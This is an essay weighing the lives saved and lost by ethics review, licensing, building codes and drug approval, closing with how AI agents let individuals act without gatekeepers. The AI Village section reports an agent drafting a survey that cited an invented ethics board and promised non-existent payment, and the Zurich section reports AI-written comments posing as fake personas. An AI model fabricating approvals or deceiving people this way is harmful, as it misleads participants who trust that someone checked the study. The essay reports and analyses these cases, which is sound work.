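Christie and colleagues made an earlier estimate for Australia using a broader approximation. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 lives. Ethics review of one cancer trial took about two months, a sixth of a year, so they attributed a sixth of those lives, or 60 deaths a year, to the wait. But some of the improvement had causes other than research, and much of the research took place abroad, where Australian committees had no influence.

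One of Hunter's three objections to Whitney and Schneider's method is that much of the delay in ISIS-2 came from informed consent, which researchers ought to obtain whether or not a board requires it. That argument justifies explaining the trial to patients, but not every word of a 1,750-word form, especially for someone having a heart attack. Regulation would still be responsible for the deaths caused by the form's unnecessary length, but not for those that an adequate explanation would have caused anyway.

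Another objection is that delaying a trial causes no deaths if the treatment turns out not to work. An average over all trials would therefore be much lower than the figure for ISIS-2. Applying Whitney and Schneider's method to every trial would account for this, but critics of ethics boards often quote the ISIS-2 figure alone.

Hunter also argues that researchers do other useful work while they wait, so a delay to one project does not much reduce the total amount of research. This argument is convincing when the researcher's time is the bottleneck. A professor with ten planned studies can write the next protocol while a board reads the last one, and may finish all ten almost as soon as without review. The argument is much less convincing when a promising drug is ready for testing and only approval is missing, because progress on another disease does not help the patients who need that drug.

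### The 2026 exchange between Pearce, Tsan and Steel

In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026), Joshua Pearce of Western University in Canada goes further than Whitney and Schneider, arguing that ethics review causes far more deaths through delay than it prevents. He says regulators and boards worry too much about patients visibly injured in experiments and too little about the unseen patients who die waiting. Board members decide which risks are acceptable for a dying patient, although they don't have the disease and lose nothing if the trial starts late.

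Pearce would let terminally ill patients decide whether to accept a study's risks, and the board would make sure they had full information. Trials would adapt as results came in, and researchers would publish the data in real time. Monitoring after a treatment's release would replace some of the testing before it. Trials would have patient councils, and patients would also sit on the independent committees that can stop a dangerous trial.

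The comparison of lives depends on how many people die from delay, though the argument about who should decide does not. Pearce's evidence for the comparison is almost entirely about gatekeepers other than ethics boards. The passage on deaths from delay draws on eleven works, none of which is a study of ethics boards. They concern the FDA's standards of proof, the late arrival of foreign drugs in China and Japan, the effects of delayed cancer drugs in Europe, and restrictions on an antipsychotic. Most of those delays arise after the main trials, when an ethics board has already approved the research. They may be serious, but faster ethics review would not end them.

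Pearce also points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce covid vaccines in about ten months. Pearce says its main innovation was organisational. The government paid for manufacturing in advance, guaranteed sales and ran steps in parallel that usually follow one another. The vaccine trials still had ethics review, so the programme is evidence that review can fit into a fast schedule.

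Min-Fu Tsan, whom Cox (2025) describes as a leading advocate of measuring how well IRBs perform, defended the existing system. Tsan's first objection was that Pearce had "no data" showing that IRB review delays trials. Pearce (2026) replies in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* that the original article cited such evidence, and quotes Tsan as conceding that review "might have caused some delay" in the past. Tsan was right about the original article's main evidence, but such data do exist, since Silberman and Kahn had found instances in which waiting for approval delayed a project.

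The reply adds three figures that bear more directly on the boards:

| Figure in Pearce's reply | What it includes |
|---|---|
| A median of 216 days to approval | Time from a kickoff call to approval by a central board, in a trauma trial that could enrol patients without advance consent |
| A median of 784 days to open a site | Time from the first submission to a regulatory authority until a stroke trial opened at a site |
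| A fall from 63 to 18.8 days | Turnaround at a board that introduced "real-time" review |

The trauma trial is unusual because American rules require researchers to consult the local community before they enrol patients who cannot consent. The stroke figure includes every other step before a site could open, not just ethics review. The fall to 18.8 days is the best evidence of the three because it shows that a board could do its work about 44 days faster, although the resulting treatments may not have reached patients 44 days sooner.

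Tsan also said that the revised Common Rule had solved the problem of multiple reviews by requiring a single IRB. Pearce replies that the requirement covers only federally funded American studies at several sites, and cites later research finding that it often moved the burden elsewhere. The requirement alone doesn't prove that the problem is solved, because a rule can remove duplicate votes without removing duplicate paperwork.

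Tsan also raised the therapeutic misconception, a participant's mistaken belief that a study is personal treatment. Sponsors usually design the trials, and a randomised trial may give a volunteer the placebo or the usual care. Pearce accepts both points but argues that a dying person may reasonably prefer some chance of getting an experimental drug to none. This argument depends on the drug being more likely to help than to harm, which is often what the trial is meant to discover. Some patients can also get experimental drugs outside a trial. Pearce notes that thousands of Americans a year receive unapproved drugs through the FDA's expanded access programme.

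Tsan also argued that dying patients already have enough access through the Right to Try Act of 2018, which lets them take some experimental drugs without the FDA's permission or ethics review. Pearce answers that only a handful of people a year use the law, partly because manufacturers don't have to supply the drugs and insurers don't have to pay for them. This is a good reply to Tsan, but it also weakens the case that approval steps are the main obstacle, because most of these patients still could not get the drugs after Congress removed two of those steps.

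Robert Steel was more sympathetic. By Pearce's summary, he agreed that deadly delays were unacceptable but doubted that giving patients more power was the right solution, because they might find it hard to judge technical evidence and some paternalism is justified. Pearce replies that patients could still defer to experts, and that competent adults should be able to decide about risks to themselves.

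Steel also worried about harm to other people. If patients can get an experimental drug outside a trial, researchers may take longer to learn whether it works, and someone has to pay for the drug. Pearce answers that patients would get the drugs as part of trials, and that companies could bear the cost in the early stages. Using trials meets Steel's objection about delay only if patients who want the drug will accept randomisation. If they insist on receiving it, the trial loses the comparison group needed to show whether the drug works.

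Steel was also concerned that evidence for some of the proposals was limited and that patient councils could add bureaucracy. Pearce calls it "intuitively obvious" that patient governance would speed things up, and offers a thought experiment in which a terrorist infects an ethics board's members with a fatal disease. They would probably meet more often and accept more risk. But they might choose differently if they were healthy volunteers, since a member about to inhale hexamethonium, the chemical that killed Ellen Roche, would want someone to spend another week searching the old medical journals.

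In the reply, Pearce narrows the claim about causes, now describing boards as one documented contributor to delay within a larger system. The evidence supports this. But Pearce still concludes that IRB delays cause more deaths than they prevent, and neither article measures either number. According to a review of Whitney's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the stricter IRB system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Both figures could be roughly right, but nobody has collected the data needed for a reliable total, which would have to cover every important trial that boards delayed and every death they prevented.

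### A hypothetical comparison of injuries and delays

This example uses invented numbers to show what researchers would have to measure. Suppose that boards review 1,000 protocols, that 10 of them would each seriously injure one person, and that one leads to a treatment that saves 600 lives a year. If review prevents half of the injuries, it averts five. If it also delays the treatment by 60 days, about 99 people die whom the treatment would have saved (600 × 60/365). If the delay is 10 days, about 16 do.

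On these assumptions review does more harm than good even if every serious injury is as bad as a death, and the delay would have to be about three days or less for it to break even. Changing one or two of the inputs can reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Serious injuries averted | Lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day delay | 5 | 99 |
| 10-day delay | 5 | 16 |
| 60-day review, but the treatment arrives only 15 days later | 5 | 25 |
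| 60-day delay, but only one protocol in 10,000 leads to such a treatment | 5 | 10 |
| 60-day review, a 15-day later treatment and one such protocol in 10,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 60-day delay, but each dangerous protocol would injure 20 people | 100 | 99 |

The share of protocols that lead to a major treatment matters as much as the delay. An estimate of one in 1,000 might be too low for a hospital that tests new cancer drugs, but it is almost certainly too high for questionnaires about shopping habits, which also rarely injure anyone. An average across all research would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of study.

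The share of injuries that review prevents is just as uncertain. The example uses half, but the share could be close to zero if boards mostly fix consent forms, or much higher if researchers abandon dangerous plans because they expect a board to read them.

The 15-day rows reflect that a late start need not delay the result by the same amount. A team may do other preparations during the review, or add hospitals later to catch up on recruitment. In a trial at 50 hospitals, one slow board may delay its own site without delaying the date when the trial has enough patients. But a board that takes only ten days could delay the result by years if it insists on a form that halves recruitment.

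To measure how much slow ethics review delays changes in patients' care, researchers could record when a study was otherwise ready to begin, when the board approved it, how quickly it then recruited and when its result changed medical practice. They could then compare similar studies that had fast and slow reviews. The number of days between application and approval is not enough to measure this delay.

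Even with perfect data, people could disagree about how to compare the two columns. Five serious injuries are usually less bad than 16 deaths, but researchers would be exposing the injured people to a risk for others' benefit, while disease would kill the patients who were waiting. According to Pearce, the philosopher Hans Jonas held that society should never sacrifice participants' welfare for a collective benefit. Pearce replies that refusing the trade is also a choice that can kill people. Someone who agrees with Jonas could accept every number in the table and still want the review, but would have no reason to want it to take 60 days if a board could do the same work in ten.

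Skipping the board would not necessarily save the lives in the right-hand column. Those lives are saved only if doctors hear of the result, trust it and change how they treat patients. The FDA can refuse data from an unreviewed trial, and a journal may decline to publish it, so a person who starts 60 days sooner without approval may get a result that never reaches other doctors.

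## Evidence on occupational licences, building permits and drug approval

Researchers have measured how some approval steps affect deaths, storm damage and prices, but nobody has counted the injuries that ethics boards prevent. When American states began to license midwives, fewer women died in childbirth. A stricter building code in Florida greatly reduced hurricane losses. Most studies of modern licensing, however, find higher prices and no better service. Economists have argued for fifty years about whether drug approval is too strict.

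### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife. This makes the effect of licensing easier to see than in a modern hospital, where a death may depend on many specialists. Midwifery was also unregulated in most states, so a new law introduced approval where there had been none.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares the change in maternal deaths in states that began to license midwives with the change over the same years in states that kept their rules. The data cover 1900 to 1940 and include 18 states with figures from both before and after the change. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births, from an average of about 650. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World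 War, so if all the benefit went to their patients, those women's death rate fell by about 18%.

Medical hygiene was improving in this period, which could have reduced deaths in childbirth without any licensing law. To check, the researchers looked at tetanus and at bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Deaths from these causes did not fall when states licensed midwives. Maternal deaths were also not falling unusually fast in states that were about to pass a law.

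The requirements varied widely. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an examination, while Wisconsin required them to graduate from a recognised school and pass a state examination. Even the least demanding licences reduced deaths by about 5%. The effect seemed larger where midwives had to attend a school, but the difference could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a few simple lessons, such as washing hands, leaving a normal labour alone and calling a doctor when something went wrong. Deaths from puerperal fever, an infection that attendants often carried from one patient to another, fell by about 8%.

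Licensing had a larger effect in towns and cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly. Maternal deaths fell by about 9% there, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% in rural areas. Stricter enforcement is a plausible explanation, though urban and rural mothers also differed in other ways.

The main weakness of the study is that states chose when to pass these laws, and may have started other health programmes at the same time. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for several of these, including federal spending on mothers' and babies' health, but could not adjust for all of them. The choice of adjustments made a large difference in their separate analysis of cities, where they estimated that deaths fell by around 20%, but by less than 7% once they allowed each city to have its own long-term trend.

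The doctors who campaigned for these laws also competed with midwives for patients, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Studies at the time found that mothers were more likely to die with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Licensing can therefore save lives even when some of its supporters stand to gain from it.

Kiser (2024) studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses. The study found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies. These laws gave women more choice of birth attendant, whereas early midwifery laws restricted a trade that had been open to anyone.

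### Modern licences, ratings and prices

Customers who hire a plumber or painter online seem to pay little attention to licences. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) analysed more than a million requests on a home-services platform. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, which the platform typically took about six days to verify before showing customers a badge. The badge did not measurably change a professional's chance of being hired, but a first customer review did increase that chance. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought such services, fewer than 1% gave licensing as one of their top three reasons for choosing someone.

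Licensing laws could still improve work across a trade, even when customers never ask about a licence. To test this, Farronato and colleagues compared states and occupations with stricter and looser requirements. Where the rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

This is good evidence about things a customer can judge, such as whether the electrician arrived on time and the lights work, but weak evidence about safety. A customer cannot see a bad connection inside a wall, and a fire five years later will not change the original review. The researchers acknowledge that ratings probably miss hidden dangers, harm to other people and serious but very rare mistakes.

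*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring safety, using sensor data on driving as well as passengers' ratings. Uber usually sends a nearby driver, so whether a passenger gets a licensed one is largely chance. The study compared drivers in New York City and New Jersey, and drivers in Houston before and after the city relaxed its rules. It found no consistent benefit from licensing. In Houston, the new drivers differed in age and experience from those who had held licences, but their ratings and driving were indistinguishable. However, driving behaviour is only a proxy for crashes, and Uber's ratings may already have kept some bad drivers off the road.

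*The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) also found that licensing was not generally associated with higher consumer ratings, and that ratings were sometimes lower. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, argues in *Evidence Is Scarce That Licensing Improves Quality or Safety* that widespread harm from unlicensed workers would probably show up in ratings. That is plausible for immediate harms, such as a bad haircut or a burnt scalp, but not for harms that take years to appear. The institute concedes that little research has examined health and safety directly.

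Some of the studies that did measure health also found no benefit from stricter rules. Anderson and colleagues describe research which found that US Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, although there was some evidence that basic dental care cost more in those states. According to EconoFact, letting nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision had no effect on infant deaths. However, these studies compared stricter rules with looser ones. Recruits from states with looser rules still grew up with licensed dentists, so the result does not show what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry.

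Economists can also estimate whether customers think licensed work is worth its higher price. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing an entire occupation raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment in it by about 29%. Customers valued the work more, but only enough to offset about 80% of the price increase. Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers gained from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bore about 70% of the loss, because their higher wages did not make up for the time they spent in training.

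That calculation assumes that customers judge the risks correctly and that nobody else gets hurt. If a careless builder drops a beam on a passer-by, the customer's willingness to pay does not reflect that harm. Kleiner and Soltas also say that their main results are uninformative about doctors, whom every state licenses. They found that customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states licensed. Extending that trend to occupations that every state licenses suggests that licensing is beneficial there, but the prediction can't be tested because there are no unlicensed states for comparison.

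The occupations that only some states license may be the ones where a licence matters least for safety. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) traced licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States were more likely to license occupations in which mistakes could seriously harm customers, and tended to license them earlier. Licensing later spread to less risky work, and the share of workers in occupations that require a licence rose from about 5% in 1950 to more than 20%. Lobbying was part of the reason. In nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a state professional association was founded.

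Licensing can also make people less safe if it leaves them without help. In *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, Oh and Kleiner (2025) studied states that began to accept licences from elsewhere. The share of people with a personal doctor or other healthcare provider rose by 6 percentage points, and the share of working-age people who had trouble with medical costs fell by 1.5 points. These figures measure access, so they don't show whether anyone became healthier.

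### Florida's building code and its enforcement

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992 and, according to The Journalist's Resource, put 11 insurance companies out of business. The damage also showed that Florida's builders had been using inadequate methods for decades. The state responded with a building code for all new homes that became law in 2001 and was one of the strictest in the country.

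In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of insurance payments to estimate that the code cut wind losses by up to 72%. Each extra dollar of building costs saved about $6 in damage, and the added cost paid for itself in about eight years. BRINK News' *Building for Disaster* gives a range of $2 to $8 saved per dollar, so the code would be worthwhile even at the low end.

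A study of this kind has to separate the effect of the code from that of a house's age, because roofs weaken over time and every house built under the new code is fairly new. Insurance payments also measure property damage, not deaths or injuries. But a roof that stays on protects the people under it, and a reduction anywhere near 72% is too large to dismiss because of these problems.

The result shows the value of a stricter standard, but it doesn't show how much permits contributed. Florida's builders also needed permits before Hurricane Andrew, and those permits did not prevent decades of poor construction. Some builders would follow a new code even without permits, because insurers ask about it, buyers want it or shops sell only compliant windows.

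Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017), in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, tried to separate the effect of the building code from the effect of enforcing it, using ratings of how well local building departments enforced the code. Both the code and good enforcement reduced wind losses, but the code accounted for much more of the reduction. This result probably understates what permits and inspections contribute, because the study compared better enforcement with worse enforcement and included no place where builders could expect nobody to check. However, places with good building departments may have had better builders to begin with.

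A more direct test would compare how houses built under the same code, with and without a permit, held up in the same storm. It would still have to account for the possibility that owners who avoid permits also buy cheaper materials.

### The 1962 drug amendments

From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. After thalidomide, Congress passed amendments in 1962 that also required them to prove that it worked. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known assessment of the amendments in 1973. He estimated from earlier years how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, and found that they introduced fewer than half that number. According to Pearce's summary of the study, the amendments had not measurably improved safety, and consumers were worse off overall because treatments arrived more slowly.

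This design is weak because other things also changed in the early 1960s. Thalidomide itself made doctors and companies more cautious, and chemists may already have found many of the easier drugs. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas used Britain as a comparison. New drugs per dollar of research fell there too, but they fell further in the United States. This suggests that the amendments caused part of the American decline, but less of it than Peltzman's before-and-after comparison implied.

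Peltzman's study also compares two versions of drug approval, before and after the 1962 amendments. Finding no safety gain from the amendments would show only that requiring proof of effectiveness added little safety to a system that already checked for danger. That would not be surprising, since the new requirement was partly meant to stop people paying for drugs that did nothing. The finding would not show that the United States could have done without approval, because Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide under the older law.

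Later work has mostly examined the harm caused by delay. In 1974 William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for drugs already available in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Pearce cites more recent examples from other countries. Of 242 drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, China had approved only 49.2%, with a median delay of 1,004 days. European patients lost an estimated 30,000 years of life because of later access to two cancer drugs. Regulators caused only some of these delays, since a company may apply late in a smaller market, and part of the European delay came from decisions about who would pay for the drugs.

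Pearce also cites Casey Mulligan's recent analysis, which found large net benefits from easing restrictions on generic drugs and approving covid vaccines faster. Pearce takes this to confirm Peltzman's main finding. But a generic drug is a copy of one that doctors already know, and the vaccines went through very large trials before most people received them. Neither case shows that approving an unfamiliar drug on much less evidence would be safe.

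### How strict drug approval should be

A regulator that demands stronger evidence approves fewer useless drugs but refuses more useful ones. Drug trials usually use a threshold of 2.5%, meaning that a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked what threshold would do the least total harm for different diseases. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which weighs each kind of error by how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

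A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a trial is large enough that a useful drug has an 80% chance of passing at the usual threshold. Raising the threshold to 25% with the same number of patients has these effects:

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved, out of 100 | Useful drugs refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 20 |
| 25% | 25 | 1.7 |

The looser standard lets through 22.5 more useless drugs and 18.3 more useful ones. If half of all tested drugs are useful, the looser standard does less harm as long as refusing a useful drug is at least 1.2 times as bad as approving a useless one. That ratio is easy to believe for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it, but much harder to believe for a mild illness, where a useless drug with bad side effects could be worse than no drug.

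Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat reached a similar conclusion using estimates of how much harm real diseases do. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. On this analysis, the FDA is wrong to apply one standard to very different diseases, and abolishing approval would further loosen a standard that is already too lax for the milder ones.

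The answer depends heavily on how many tested drugs work. If only one in ten does, a regulator using the looser threshold in the example approves about 11 extra useless drugs for each extra useful one. The looser threshold is then worth using only if refusing a useful drug is at least about 11 times as bad as approving a useless one. A looser standard can also do harm that the table leaves out. A dying patient who takes a useless drug may miss the chance to try a better one, and companies may run smaller trials if weaker evidence is enough.

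Regulators can reduce this problem by approving a drug provisionally and continuing to collect data. Japan does this for some regenerative treatments. HeartSheet, a treatment for severe heart failure made from the patient's own muscle cells, received provisional approval, but its makers could not later confirm its benefits and it never won full approval. Whether giving patients early access counts as a failure depends on how much the treatment cost them, how much it hurt them, and what else they could have tried.

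### Which features go with safety gains

Safety gains were clearest when approval steps targeted a known cause of harm with a precaution that someone could check. Midwives were spreading infection, and examiners or public health nurses could teach them to work cleanly. Hurricanes were tearing roofs off, and inspectors could check how builders had fastened them.

Certificate-of-need laws are a useful contrast. A hospital must get state approval before it builds or expands certain facilities, but approval depends mainly on whether the area needs them. *The Relationship Between Certificate of Need Laws and Mortality* (Cantor, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) compared states that repealed these laws between 1979 and 2004 with states that kept them. Repeal did not change the overall death rate, and deaths from cancer fell for a short time.

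| Approval step | Could customers easily see the danger? | What the gatekeeper checked | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early midwife licences | No | Cleanliness and basic skills | 7–8% fewer maternal deaths |
| Florida's building code | No | Resistance to wind | Up to 72% lower wind losses |
| Stricter licences for home services | Sometimes | Education, training and other requirements | Higher prices, no better ratings |
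| Licences for Uber drivers | Partly | Whether the driver met local licensing rules | No consistent gain in ratings or driving |
| Certificates of need | No | Mainly whether the area needed the facility | No change in overall deaths after repeal |
| Proof that a drug works | No | Results of trials | Fewer new drugs, no safety gain that Peltzman could measure |

Approval steps make sense for hidden dangers, because customers cannot protect themselves from something they cannot see. But a hidden danger does not guarantee that the approval step will work. Patients are poor judges of dentistry, yet stricter dental licensing did not improve recruits' teeth. A checkable standard is not enough either, since a trial can show clearly whether a drug works without making the drugs on sale any safer.

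Harm to third parties is also a good reason to require approval, but none of these studies isolates it. Kleiner and Soltas's point about passers-by is the best argument for it. A homeowner may be happy to accept a weak roof at a lower price, but the neighbour whose window it breaks and the family that buys the house ten years later did not agree to the risk.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement matters. Midwife licences saved more lives in cities, where officials enforced them more strictly, and Florida's better building departments reduced losses beyond the effect of the code. Neither comparison was randomised. New York City went further than most by requiring midwives to let officials inspect their homes and equipment at any time. Unlike a one-time licence, an inspection can catch someone who passed an examination and then stopped taking precautions.

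Part of this pattern may come from what researchers chose to measure. The studies that found large gains counted deaths or damage, while many of those that found none used online review ratings. A study of house fires might find a benefit from licensing electricians that Farronato and colleagues could not detect. But the research on nurse practitioners and certificates of need shows that counting deaths does not always reveal a benefit. The pattern is a reasonable guide to where approval is likely to help, but the cases are too few and too different to establish a rule.

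It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit depends on requiring permission. North Carolina made midwives wash their hands years before it required them to have a licence. A midwife who learned to work cleanly would have protected her patients even without a licence, and a well-fastened roof resists the wind even without a permit. The permit adds a second person who may notice if the roof is badly fastened.

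## How AI lets individuals act without approval

A building official can check a large extension only if somebody applies for a permit. The owner used to need an engineer or an experienced builder, who knew a permit was required and could lose a licence by ignoring that. An AI agent can now supply much of the engineer's knowledge, but it has no licence to lose. The owner still needs the permit, but perhaps nobody else on the project has a strong reason to insist on it.

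### Ways round a gatekeeper

Professionals have duties as well as skills. A doctor should refuse to prescribe a reckless dose, and a lawyer may not file a claim that has no legal basis. Someone who asks a chatbot for the same help gets much of the skill without the duties. Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, which replaces part of the professional's judgement. But a chatbot may have only the information the user types, and the user can leave out a heart condition or an earlier court ruling.

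AI also lets more private individuals do research that the Common Rule does not cover. This gap mattered less when a serious study needed a statistician, a research library and trained interviewers, because researchers usually got these through a university with an ethics board. An individual with an agent can now plan a study, write the questionnaire and analyse the answers. Often no board has jurisdiction, so the person may not be breaking any law.

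An approval step can also fail even when everyone follows it. If agents write applications faster than committee members can read them, the members must either let the queue grow or read less carefully, and a hurried approval leads to the same certificate as a careful one. A clear, well-referenced protocol also becomes weaker evidence that the applicant knows the subject, because an agent can write one for somebody who doesn't.

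AI can also imitate the signs of approval. Participants usually see only a committee's name, perhaps a reference number, and a consent form with the usual headings. In He Jiankui's case, somebody apparently had to forge signatures. A language model can invent an ethics board without anybody planning a fraud, because it has learned from real consent forms, which often mention one.

### What agents can do in late 2026

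The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model at its high-effort setting. No other model in its results table scored above 21.3%.

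An agent that fails on nearly six projects in ten can still be useful to an expert, who can throw away the bad work. It is riskier for someone who wants to avoid experts, such as a homeowner who cannot tell whether the agent's structural drawing is sound.

Agents can do some specialised work at a very high level. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards probably would not stop a person from running a survey about sleep without an ethics review, because the survey does not pose the kind of danger they are meant to prevent.

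Professional scientists still supervise AI systems closely. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages between 1,819 academic scientists and ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. An amateur can ask the same questions but is less likely to notice when an answer needs checking.

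### Paul Conyngham and his dog's vaccine

In 2024 Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, learned that his dog Rosie had cancer. Surgery and chemotherapy failed. Conyngham is an engineer with machine learning experience but no background in biology. According to *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI...* (Ma, 2026), ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and directed him to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). He paid the centre to sequence DNA from Rosie and the tumour. He then used chatbots to look for mutated proteins that the immune system might recognise, and modelled them with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

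Several people could have stopped Conyngham, and one company did block his first plan by refusing to supply an existing immunotherapy drug that looked suitable. Pall Thordarson, who directs UNSW's RNA Institute, then agreed to make a vaccine for Rosie alone, and the institute produced it in less than two months. Accounts differ on who designed it. Roberts, in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, quotes Thordarson as saying that Conyngham finished the design and the laboratory put it through its normal process. The oncologist Justin Stebbing, writing in Information Age, says the university's experts reviewed Conyngham's data and designed the final molecule.

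Conyngham also needed ethics approval to give Rosie the vaccine. POZ's *Man Cures Dog* quotes him as saying, "You can't just willy-nilly create a vaccine in Australia." He spent two hours a night for three months, or about 180 hours, on a 100-page application, and the UNSW researchers still could not inject the dog. The founder of a canine cancer charity then told Rachel Allavena, a veterinary researcher at the University of Queensland, about the case. Allavena already ran trials of experimental immunotherapies in dogs, and OverSixty reports that she told The Australian her existing ethics approval would cover the vaccine. Rosie had a first injection in December 2025 and a booster in February.

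The laboratory, the vet and the ethics committee could all still refuse, so AI did not bypass ethics review in this case. It did much of the tumour analysis that a biologist would otherwise have done. Without it, they would probably never have received the request. Thordarson's team had made hundreds of mRNA molecules but never a cancer vaccine.

*Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, questions the need for an ethics committee, since the vaccine could affect only Rosie and her owner could consent for her. The low risk to others is a good argument for a short form but a weaker one for no review, because a desperate owner may agree to a painful treatment that the dog would be better off without. The paperwork may also have caused less delay than it seems. Roberts writes that Conyngham worked on the application while the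 laboratory made the vaccine, so if both started together, the application added only about a month.

Most of Rosie's tumours shrank, but she had also received a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, and Thordarson said it was difficult to tell which treatment had done more. *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), a press release from Gamgee, a company Conyngham founded, says the cancer returned after a later surgery and implies that Rosie has since died. Gamgee is now testing personalised vaccines on other dogs in formal veterinary studies with eligibility rules. One dog's case could not show whether the vaccine worked, and a study large enough to find out needs vets, owners and regulators to cooperate.

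The case also became famous because the dog got better. If ten other owners tried something similar and their dogs died sooner, newspapers would be much less likely to report it. Money can matter as much as AI. In The Cancer Letter's *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* (2026), the founding chief executive of the software company GitLab describes taking charge of his own treatment for bone cancer. Someone with his wealth can hire scientists instead of asking a chatbot.

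### The AI Village experiment

AI agents have also tried to run their own study on people. In the AI Village, a public demonstration run by AI Digest, models from several companies each have a computer with internet access and share a group chat. In 2025 AI Digest gave six of them two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. They chose to study how much people trust recommendations from AI.

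Tekofsky's *Research Robots* reports that the agents' first plan had 90 experimental variations and needed 126 participants, some of whom were supposed to attend in person, although the agents had no rooms and no money. The agents eventually recruited 39 people to an online survey. It asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was meant to determine which version they saw. But the agents never built the different versions, so everyone answered the same questions and there was no experiment to analyse.

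One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5, drafted a separate survey that promised payment and cited an ethics review board, neither of which existed, but it never sent the survey. AI Digest's staff also worried that the group's main plan would mislead people by promising money, confidentiality and ethics approval, so they told the agents to reconsider it, in effect acting as gatekeepers. A person running the same agents at home without reading their drafts might have let the promises through.

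Websites blocked much of the recruitment, according to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a log that another AI model summarised and that may contain errors. The agents could not pass tests meant to keep out bots, and some lost their social media accounts. A staff member paid $59 a month for a survey tool that would accept more than ten responses. One agent emailed more than 25 professors, with almost no success.

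The agents of 2025 lost track of their own design, but those of late 2026 are far better at finishing long projects. The invented ethics board may be a more lasting problem, because a more capable agent could make the same false claim in a survey that works and reaches thousands of people. One unsent draft does not show how often agents do this.

An ethics board would probably have had little to do here, since US rules usually exempt studies like this anonymous survey about trust. The danger was that participants would believe somebody had checked the study.

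### The University of Zurich's study on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were, and did not tell users that AI wrote them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers' accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

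An ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 and considered the study "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers later acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify disobeying the rules.

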